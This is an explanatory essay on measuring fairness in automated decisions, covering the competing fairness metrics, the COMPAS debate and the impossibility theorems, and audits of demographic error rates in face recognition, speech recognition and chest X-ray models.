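Demographic parity rests on the moral idea that jobs, loans and university places should reach groups in proportion to their numbers. It appeals to people who distrust the records of who is qualified, because the formula doesn't use those records. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether the system selects the right people. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a system can meet it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, which can happen by accident if the training data contain few examples of the second group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members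 of a minority to justify discriminating against the group later. If the proportion of qualified people differs between groups, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity.

The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as one number by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. In the earlier example of 1,200 applicants, the network selected 380 of 1,000 people in group A (38%) and 54 of 200 in group B (27%), so group B's impact ratio is 0.71. Under the American four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. According to the National Law Review (2026), the guidelines define a selection procedure broadly enough to include AI screening tools, and an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must show that it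 is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, since an employer that fails it may still be able to justify the practice, and passing it does not rule out discrimination.

The impact ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. If a bank approves 99% of one group and 97% of another, the ratio for approvals is 0.98, but refusals are three times as common in the second group.

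The US government is now abandoning parts of the guidelines. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the four agencies, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review reports that the commission had earlier said rescinding its interpretation would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026).

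### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity. It consists of two equations:

P(selected | suitable, A) = P(selected | suitable, B)

P(selected | unsuitable, A) = P(selected | unsuitable, B)

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. The moral idea is that equally suitable people should run the same risk of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. Equal opportunity requires only equal false negative rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. A lender could satisfy it by approving 80% of reliable borrowers in both groups, while approving 10% of unreliable borrowers in one group and 50% in the other. Unreliable borrowers in the second group would then be five times as likely to end up with debts they cannot pay.

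Equalised odds can mislead too. Hardt and colleagues imagine a world in which the chance of repaying a loan depends only on wealth, and one racial group is richer. A score based only on wealth violates equalised odds. To satisfy it, the lender has to adjust the score by race, so two applicants with the same wealth and the same chance of repaying get different scores. In a second imaginary world, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with race or a close proxy, such as the language spoken at home. That looks like racial profiling, and equalised odds rightly rules it out.

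The researchers then choose numbers that make scores, outcomes and group membership follow exactly the same pattern in both worlds. An auditor with only these data cannot tell which world they come from. This limit applies to every measure based only on these data, including demographic parity and the next two measures.

### Scores that mean the same thing

Predictive parity looks at the people whom the system selected and asks how many of them were suitable:

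P(suitable | selected, A) = P(suitable | selected, B)

Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of people selected by the system who are suitable. Equal PPV reflects the moral idea that a positive decision should be equally trustworthy for every group. However, PPV doesn't count suitable people the system rejects. Suppose group A has 400 suitable people and group B has 80. The system selects 320 suitable and 80 unsuitable people from group A, and 8 suitable and 2 unsuitable people from group B. PPV is 80% in both groups, but the system has missed 20% of the suitable people in group A and 90% of those in group B.

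Calibration within groups applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Of the people with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% should be suitable in each group:

P(suitable | score s, A) = P(suitable | score s, B) = s

If scores aren't calibrated within each group, an employer has a reason to read the same score differently depending on the applicant's group. But calibrated scores can still be uninformative. Suppose 40% of each group is suitable, and a developer gives everyone in group B a score of 0.4 while separating strong from weak applicants in group A. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet with a threshold of 0.7 nobody in group B gets an interview. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity either. Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the people above the threshold may have mostly high scores in one group and borderline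 scores in the other.

### Comparing one person with another

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, compares people instead of groups. For a yes-or-no decision about two people, x and y, it requires:

|P(x selected) − P(y selected)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different the two people are in ways that matter for the task. If d is 0.1, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. The moral idea is to treat like cases alike, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's "justice as consistency". The results depend heavily on the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator might impose d or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public.

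Even when people agree on the similarity measure d, a whole group can suffer. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender shows everyone with a low score a deliberately hostile advertisement. The lender treats similar people the same way, but it repels 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

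Software testers often use a narrower version, changing only the protected characteristics in a record and checking whether the output changes. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, searched deep networks for the records whose outputs varied most under such changes. In one network that predicts income, with 90 possible combinations of protected characteristics, the worst record found in a search produced about 18 distinguishable outputs on average. This kind of test leaves all proxies unchanged, so a hiring network that penalises career gaps could pass it.

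Counterfactual fairness tries to deal with proxies. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(prediction if group = a | x, a) = P(prediction if group = a′ | x, a)

Here x is the person's record, a is the person's actual group, and a′ is any other group. Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what. The analyst infers the person's hidden traits from the record, switches the group in the model, recalculates everything that depends on the group, including proxies, and makes the prediction again.

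In the paper's example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. Members of one race also tend to buy red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race. In a simple linear model, adding race as a variable makes the prices fair because the model can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

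Counterfactual fairness rests on the moral idea that nobody should do worse, even indirectly, because of the group they were born into. But a mistaken causal model can make an unfair system look fair. If the insurer's model leaves out the influence of race on the choice of car, charging more for red cars counts as counterfactually fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects more generally that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to compare. Researchers also disagree about how much the measure adds to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues for the claim in its title, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects it.

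### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these measures became widely known in 2016 because of COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is not a deep-learning system; *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) calls it a statistical method. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

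Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at most thresholds, but its error rates differed between Black and white defendants across the range of thresholds. After adjustment for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a wrong high-risk rating were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Within two years, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending.

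### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova explains the result with an identity that follows from the definitions. In a group of N people with base rate p, the system correctly flags

true positives = p × N × (1 − FNR)

where FNR is the false negative rate. The PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives, so

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p) × N people who should not be flagged. Substituting and cancelling N gives

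FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, everything on the right is equal except p/(1−p). Their false positive rates therefore have to differ, unless the system makes no false positives or finds no true ones. Here is the calculation for two groups with a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
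| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| True positives | 400 of 500 | 200 of 250 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 250 |
| False positives | 100 of 500 | 50 of 750 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

People who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be falsely flagged in group A as in group B. According to the identity, reducing group A's false positive rate to 6.7% while keeping its PPV at 80% would require the system to miss 73% of the group's reoffenders. Chouldechova puts the equivalent figure for Black defendants in the COMPAS data at around 70%. The developer could instead level down by making the system worse for group B until that group's false positive rate also reached 20%. Group B's PPV would then fall to 57%, and nobody in group A would benefit.

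Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted property, and the same for people who don't. A system can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly.

To prove this, let y be the average score of people with the property and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). With a base rate of 50%, x equals 1 − y, and with a base rate of 25%, it equals a third of 1 − y. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

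Fairness measures can agree when base rates are equal, but they don't always. Both groups in the earlier hiring example had a base rate of 40%, yet the network missed suitable people in group B twice as often. The theorem holds regardless of how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a deep network, a regression and a judge.

### Can people live with the conflict?

Exact equality is impossible in most cases, but near-equality may be good enough. A hypothetical tool with the COMPAS base rates and error rates of 35% for both groups would have a PPV of 66% for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Some courts might accept that 12-point gap to get equal error rates. Chouldechova finds that letting the PPVs differ by even five points allows a wide range of error rates. The gap grows with the difference in base rates, though. In the example with base rates of 50% and 25%, equal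 error rates of 20% would give PPVs of 80% and 57%. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a system very nearly meets all three of their conditions, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

Another reply is that the right measure depends on who suffers from each error. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, a false positive rate of 20% adds an average of 2.4 months to the sentences of people who would not have reoffended, compared with 0.8 months at a rate of 6.7%. That is a good reason to focus on false positives. But some probation services use risk scores to decide whom to help, and there the people who lose out are those the system misses. This reply works well when one error is clearly worse, but less well in sentencing, where a false positive harms the defendant and a false negative may harm a future victim. Chouldechova cites estimates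 that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive, a range wide enough to support very different thresholds.

In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) let stakeholders assign weights to eight fairness measures and to accuracy, then train a model to fit those weights. This makes the compromise explicit, but somebody still has to decide whose weights to use.

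The most radical reply is that the base rates may reflect injustice. COMPAS researchers know only which reoffenders the police caught, and in the national figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group A and only half in group B. The records would show base rates of 50% and 25%, as in the table, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Kusner and colleagues describe a city in which some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police, and note that enforcing equal opportunity on those records would not correct the unfairness.

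This argument is strong for arrests but weak for a disease such as breast cancer, which really is far more common in women than in men. The hardest cases are those in which the records are accurate but injustice produced the facts they record. If prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, more of that group will default on loans. Under counterfactual fairness, a lender may not hold that against them, but a lender who follows this rule may give some people loans they cannot repay. Statistics cannot settle this disagreement, which is about who should bear the harm caused by the employers' prejudice.

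### When the groups look equal but their combinations do not

A system can satisfy a measure for race and for sex and still fail badly for the two together. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that selects all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. With 250 people in each combination, the results are:

| Selected | Men | Women | Total |
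|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | |

The impact ratio is 1 by race and by sex, but 0 for Black women and for white men. Kearns and colleagues saw milder versions of this when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports their later finding that common techniques for enforcing fairness often equalised results for single characteristics but not for combinations.

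Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because 18 yes-or-no characteristics produce 262,144 of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, so no efficient method is likely to succeed every time, but ordinary learning methods can often find it in practice. The researchers used simple regressions to train a classifier on data about crime in American communities, and its false positive rates were roughly equal across a very large family of groups defined by 18 protected characteristics. An auditor cannot demand equality for every conceivable group, because any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong.

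The four-fifths rule also takes no account of group size. If the most-selected group has a selection rate of 38% and a combined group has ten applicants, inviting three of them gives an impact ratio of 0.79, which fails the rule, but inviting a fourth would pass it. In two groups of 100,000, selection rates of 38% and 31% give a ratio of 0.82, which passes even though the second group receives 7,000 fewer invitations. Ferrara proposes a size-adaptive method that uses a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities, for small ones. The method also gives the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size.

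### Systems that write free text

Most of these measures count decisions, and all except demographic parity, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness also compare those decisions with a true answer. A large language model that scores job applications produces a number, so every measure applies as before. If the same model writes a reference letter, there is no threshold and no single correct letter, so "false positive rate" has no obvious meaning. The model may also write a different letter each time, and the same wording can help one applicant and harm another.

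One option is to convert the text into a number, such as how often a letter mentions ability, and compare group averages. Such a number could replace the selection rate in the ratio that Rahman and colleagues use for yes-or-no predictions. But the result would depend on whether the number captured what matters to an employer. Counting positive words, for instance, would give a letter credit for calling a woman "helpful".

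Individual fairness adapts more easily because it compares the range of outputs that two people might get and doesn't need a correct output. Akash and colleagues' method suggests a way to compare more than two people at a time, by giving the model the same career history under many names and counting the clearly different kinds of letter it produces. They built the method for classification networks, where the difference between two scores is simple to measure. For letters, someone would first have to decide which differences in wording matter, and no measure for free text is yet as well established as equalised odds is for classifiers.

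## Error rates by group in faces, speech and medical images

Error rates are easiest to measure when a system's output can be checked against a right answer. A photograph shows a particular person, a recording contains particular words, and a patient either has a collapsed lung or doesn't. A researcher collects examples, notes which group each person belongs to, runs the system on the examples and counts the mistakes in each group. This doesn't require access to the network's weights, so outsiders can test a product even if its maker keeps the design secret.

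The test has to use the same threshold for every group, because that is how customers use the product. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that most academic studies of face recognition instead compare false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate, which hides any gap in false positives and misstates the gap in false negatives. The number of people in the test matters more than the number of photographs. If a matcher confuses two people once, it will probably do so again, so ten photographs of one person are less informative than one photograph each of ten people.

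### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru made this kind of test famous with *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by sex and by skin type, using a dermatologists' scale. They sent the photographs to three commercial services that classify faces by sex. IBM and Face++, a Chinese provider, said their services used deep learning, while Microsoft mentioned only statistical algorithms.

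| Share of faces misclassified | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Two of the services were wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on newer versions and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had already fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that publicity helped bring the rates down, though five companies are too few to prove it. IBM gave up general-purpose face analysis in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering guesses about sex, so the 2018 figures describe products that no longer exist in that form.

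They also never described face recognition. Guessing someone's sex from one photograph is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and Grother and colleagues point out that people had widely cited such studies as evidence about recognition. The confusion has lasted. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, still lists it among the common faults in news coverage. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software for free.)

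### How a face matcher makes mistakes

A face matcher can compare people who were not in its training data. It finds the face in each photograph and turns it into a list of numbers, typically using a neural network trained on photographs labelled by identity. It then compares the two lists to produce a similarity score, and the photographs count as a match if the score reaches a threshold. NIST tests matchers as black boxes, so a product's design often stays undisclosed.

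A phone or a passport gate makes one comparison, between the person present and one stored face. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database. Many search systems do this by scoring the photograph against every face on file, which multiplies even a tiny chance of error. If two different people match with probability f, and the database holds n people with whom a confusion is possible, then

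chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≈ n × f

The approximation works while n × f is small. NIST gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men on file. The system wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in ten million, and it never matches a woman to a man. These small error rates add up over a search of the whole database. A search for a woman who is not on file has a chance of about 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20% of returning somebody (18% by the exact formula). For a man the chance is 0.8%. A search for a woman is therefore about 25 times as likely to return a false match, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

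The formula fails for systems that search in other ways, such as by using an index to skip most comparisons or by adjusting each score to the rest of the database. According to NIST, some of these systems keep false alarms more stable, so the only way to find out how one behaves is to test it as a search system.

### NIST's results in 2019 and now

For their 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

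With good application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. False positives were also more common for women than men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, and some very accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap. The Chinese results are a strong reason to suspect the training data, because they show that East Asian faces aren't inherently hard to tell apart.

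False negatives followed a different pattern, which varied with the type of photograph. In mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, they were most common for Asian and American Indian people. In hurried border photographs, they were generally most common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives examples of how photography causes false negatives: too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, or a camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall traveller. It also reports that false positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. Better photography can therefore reduce the gaps in false negatives but may do little about those in false positives.

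NIST has kept testing since 2019, and its current results show the same pattern. Its search experiment now uses 858,098 application photographs and a database of about 350,000 people, with region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. In one of NIST's examples, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of East European women. In another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high. Part of that difference arises because the database holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which creates more chances for a false match. After adjusting for this, the rate is still roughly 60 times as high.

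Age makes the differences larger. NIST reports results for one matcher from Innovatrics, with a threshold chosen to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate was one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

Overall accuracy has since improved a great deal. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) expects a search with a leading recent algorithm to succeed every time if the person is on file, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. He lists demographics among the remaining caveats. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic gaps also persisted in NIST's latest one-to-one results. NIST advises customers to know their own algorithm and to set the threshold for whichever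 group has the most false positives.

### The matcher on the Police National Database

The UK's National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the effects of following or ignoring that advice. It evaluates a matcher from the company Cognitec but does not disclose whether the software is a deep network. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, trained operators in all police forces used this matcher to search the Police National Database. An operator submits a picture of an unknown person, the software returns the most similar faces on file, and officers review them.

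The laboratory mixed photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). The volunteer's own reference photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, so every candidate the matcher returned in those 3,914 was a mistake.

Without a threshold, the matcher ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were present, but it also returns candidates when the person is absent. The table gives the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one false candidate. Next to the threshold, it gives the share of present people whom the matcher identified correctly.

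| Threshold | Correct identifications | False candidates: white | Asian | Black | Gap, Black and white | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 39.4 points | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 21.3 points | 9.9 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 5.5 points | about 140 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6 points | none |
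| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | none |

As the setting rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap in percentage points shrinks while the ratio rises sharply. A critic and a defender of the police could each accurately cite a different column. The number of people affected depends on the percentages, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how much harm a setting does.

The ratio grows as the threshold rises because of the shape of the score distributions. Suppose the scores of non-matching faces follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's curve one standard deviation higher. With a threshold one standard deviation above the lower group's average, 16% of its scores and 50% of the other group's pass, a ratio of about 3. At two standard deviations the shares are 2.3% and 16%, a ratio of 7, and at three they are 0.13% and 2.3%, a ratio of 17. The matcher is no more biased at one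 threshold than at another, because the distributions stay the same.

Averages by ethnicity also hid a large difference between Black women and Black men. At 0.80, 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false candidate, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian people, the rate was lower for women (3.0%) than for men (5.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

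These rates come from few people. The volunteers included 60 Black women, and the standard error of their 9.9% rate is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The white rate is even less certain, with a standard error as large as the rate itself, because a single volunteer accounts for all the errors. The ratio of 140 is therefore very imprecise, but a large gap almost certainly exists, since chance would produce one like it less than once in a thousand tests.

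Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false candidates but created a gap in correct identifications. The matcher then identified 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers who were in the database, and only 83% of Black men. At 0.85, both problems were fairly small on these photographs. False candidates were rare, and the matcher correctly identified 97% of Black volunteers, 97% of white volunteers and 99% of Asian volunteers. When police set the threshold, they have to weigh such errors against lost leads.

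### Who suffers from a false candidate

The 9.9% describes a risk to people in the database who look like the Black women the police are searching for. A person on file who is returned as a false candidate may become a suspect in a crime that she had nothing to do with. The error does not harm the woman in the submitted picture, who is unknown and, in these searches, absent from the database. Because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person searched for, the burden falls largely on other Black women.

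The harm depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results for a threshold of 0.70 as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as recorded arrests. White men made up 69% of the people searched for, but only 29% of the false candidates at the top of the list. Asian men made up 7% of the people searched for and 27% of the false candidates, and Black women 1% and 9%. These shares are illustrative and are not estimates for the Police National Database, because the laboratory's database held equal numbers of each group, unlike a real one.

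Who is harmed by a face recognition error depends on how the system is used. When police use live recognition on a street, a false match can lead an officer to stop a passer-by. NIST notes that at an aircraft gate, a false positive lets a stowaway board, which harms the airline, while a false negative requires a passenger to show a paper ticket.

### Two other police matchers

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same photographs to test the matcher that the Home Office intends for a new national service. The matcher's design is also undisclosed. The lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3981 and the highest for two different people was 3051, so any threshold between them gave no errors and therefore no disparity between groups.

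A product that makes no errors on easy photographs could still be biased on harder ones. The laboratory looked for such bias by moving the threshold until errors appeared. Scores from different products are not comparable, so the fairest way to compare products is at settings that give a similar overall rate of false candidates.

| Searches returning a false candidate | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 |
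|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

None of the Idemia differences at this setting was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large in more than one test in twenty. At a looser setting, where 5% of searches returned a false candidate, only the difference by age was significant, although the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. At a much stricter setting, where the matcher found 95% of the people who were present, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference. The Idemia matcher's error rates still differ between some groups, but they are far more even than Cognitec's at comparable settings. This matters for the argument about remedies because the police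 could choose a less biased matcher rather than give up matching altogether.

The evidence on live recognition is weaker. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused video from 2022 in which each of the volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times. The matcher, made by the company Corsight and also of undisclosed design, compared faces in the video with a watchlist of about 180,000. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, it recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the list and raised seven false alerts. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups.

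Those seven alerts involved only three people. Judging by the published rates, five concerned the same Black woman, and one Asian man and one Black man accounted for the other two. With so few people affected, the test could hardly have detected even a large disparity. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people, and the differences became significant. Black women set off a false alert on 2.7% of their walks past the cameras, and white volunteers set off none. At 40, the rates were 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. The same bias is probably present at 55, where the test was too small to measure it.

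The laboratory nevertheless classed the matcher as equitable at a threshold of 55, and at 50 its verdict depended on the size of the watchlist. It counted a difference between groups as inequitable only if the difference was statistically significant and also mattered in practice, which it judged by police guidance that false alerts should stay below one in 1,000. Real watchlists are smaller than 180,000 faces, and a list a tenth the size should produce about a tenth of the false alerts. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is one in 375 with 18,000 faces, which fails, and one in 3,750 with 1,800 faces, which passes, although the ratio between groups is the same. This is a defensible way to judge harm, but it lets a system with unequal error rates count as equitable as long as errors are rare.

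Even a low rate of false alerts can produce several in a large crowd. The laboratory estimates that 35,000 people passed the cameras on one day in Oxford Street. With 18,000 faces on the list, a crowd of that size would produce about six false alerts at a threshold of 55 and about eighteen at a threshold of 50.

### Blurred pictures, small groups and human reviewers

The laboratory's still photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but police may have only a blurred frame from a security camera. Grother's talk gives an example of two different people receiving a high similarity score from pictures of 32 by 24 pixels, and he reports that turning the head away from the camera increases both kinds of error. NIST says that whether poor pictures widen or narrow the gap between groups depends on the algorithm, and that researchers have yet to describe the effect fully.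 A clean result on good photographs therefore doesn't guarantee one on bad photographs, and a 10% error rate on good photographs can't simply be scaled up to estimate the rate on bad ones.

None of the three reports gives separate error rates for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. They also give none for young Black women, although the Cognitec matcher made most of its errors on women, Black people and people in their twenties. Broad categories can also hide differences. NIST keeps East and South Asians separate because they look too different for a combined average to mean much, whereas the British reports use a single Asian category.

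Finally, all three reports assess the software without the officers who review its candidates. Careful officers might reject nearly all the false candidates, but a careless review might lead to an arrest, as has happened in the United States. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex and on those of the people in the pictures.

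### Speech recognition

A transcript rarely has just one mistake, so researchers who test speech recognition count words. They compare the software's transcript with one made by a person:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues compared error rates for Black and white speakers in services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The companies did not disclose their designs, but deep networks were by then standard for speech recognition. The researchers used excerpts from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched across the two groups by length and by the speakers' age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and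 23%.

The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript is useless when it has errors in more than half its words, 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers. People who dictate messages because of a disability would notice that difference every day.

To find the cause, the researchers compared short phrases that a Black and a white speaker had both said word for word. The services still made about twice as many errors for Black speakers. Grammar and vocabulary could not explain this, so the systems probably processed Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm less accurately, most likely because the training data included too few Black speakers. Differences in region or recording may also have contributed, because the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the East Coast, and the two groups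 were recorded for separate collections.

Companies have since replaced these services, and newer systems have introduced a kind of error that the word error rate was not designed to measure. Whisper, a deep network that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes writes whole sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found such inventions in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of recordings of other people. Long pauses seemed to trigger the inventions. The gap is small, but a fluent invented sentence is harder to spot than a garbled word. Over a third of the invented sentences contained something harmful, such as violence or a false association. The gaps measured in 2020 are out of date, but *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025), a public ranking of speech systems by accuracy and equality, still reports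 significant differences between demographic groups for leading models.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

The "right answer" for a medical image is itself a judgement, a difficulty that work on faces and speech mostly avoids. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues faced this difficulty in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They trained a 121-layer deep network on about 707,000 X-rays from three American collections, and measured how often it labelled patients healthy when their records showed some disease. These false negatives are dangerous because a hospital that used the network to sort patients might leave sick people waiting.

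The network missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It often missed disease even more frequently in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The same groups also tended to have fewer false alarms. If the network were only less accurate for these patients, it would make more errors of both kinds, so the researchers concluded that it was too inclined to label them healthy. In the terms used for the police tests, their scores had shifted relative to a common threshold.

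In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected that faulty labels and differences between the patient groups could create the same pattern. The labels came from software that read radiologists' written reports. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and the network misses 20 of them, a rate of 10%. If the labelling software also marks 50 healthy patients as ill, and the network correctly calls them healthy, the test will count 70 misses among 250 patients, or 28%. If this mistake is more common for one group, a fair network will look biased. The objection shows only that this test could not settle whether the network was fair.

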